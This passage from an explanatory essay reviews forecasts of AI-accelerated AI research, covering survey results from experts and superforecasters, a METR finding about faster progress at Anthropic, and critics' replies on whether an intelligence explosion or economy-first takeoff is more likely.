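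In 2025, forecasters thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about a threefold acceleration before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave it a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent.

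They also said how their forecasts would change if AI passed certain tests. When asked to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5 percent. Neither group would have learned much from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, because many participants expected that by 2027 anyway, and a result everyone expects is generally weak evidence, even if it is impressive.

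METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't settle the pilot's question, because two years at twice the old pace would bring four years' worth of progress, not six, and METR measured only one company. But METR's baseline starts in March 2024, and Ho and colleagues found that the pace of progress across the industry had already nearly doubled by about then. So the recent pace may be closer to three times the pilot's earlier baseline than it seems, though index points don't convert exactly into effective compute.

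The groups disagreed much more about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median was above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts tended to assume that such an acceleration meant AI with general human abilities, which would transform energy use. Many superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent this. The medians are only suggestive, because there were so few participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. But they show that evidence of faster AI research could bring forecasters closer to agreement on capabilities without resolving their disagreement about the economy.

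### Replies to the 2027 forecast

In the AI Futures Project's model, the step from superhuman AI researchers to AI that beats experts at nearly everything consists of more AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report contains no evidence about this step. People who expect slow progress often accept that AI research will accelerate, but they think a shortage of data from other fields will hold back broader abilities. Both sides would expect METR's findings, so the likelihood ratio of those findings on this question is close to one.

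Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers as much as seven times faster, the level he had earlier used to explain METR's result. On his calculation, a company with that much help would rather dismiss 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's staff or 30 percent of its compute to keep frontier AI instead of going back to the older GPT-5.2. From this, Tadepalli calculates that researchers are about 1.3 times faster, enough to speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent. This probably understates AI's effect at Anthropic, because the question leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave and the answers come from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true speedup to be somewhat higher.

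Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that the forecast combines. He considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more compute. The report counts against the extreme view that extra research labour achieves almost nothing unless compute also grows faster. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Doubts about AI's role in the speed-up weaken the evidence for a strong feedback loop but don't eliminate it. If researchers got more progress than expected from the same effort, AI labour should also achieve more when it arrives, unless hiring or compute for experiments also grew much faster.

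The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in September that delegating tasks to AI, automating whole processes, making faster progress and starting an intelligence explosion are distinct. He expects people to keep doing the work that is hard to specify as a task, and so to remain a bottleneck. METR's later finding weakens part of this argument, because METR measured faster progress directly instead of inferring it from delegated tasks. The finding doesn't show that AI can do without the human work between those tasks, and METR found that AI on its own could not yet contribute much to the most important parts of training.

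These critics doubt the date or strength of the surge, but they don't predict that broad automation will come first. Erdil and Barnett do predict this, and someone who shares their view could accept METR's finding if much of the speed-up came from extra compute for experiments. In that case, progress should level off when that compute stops growing. If Anthropic's models kept improving faster while its research compute stayed roughly constant, the finding would be much harder to reconcile with an economy-first takeoff.
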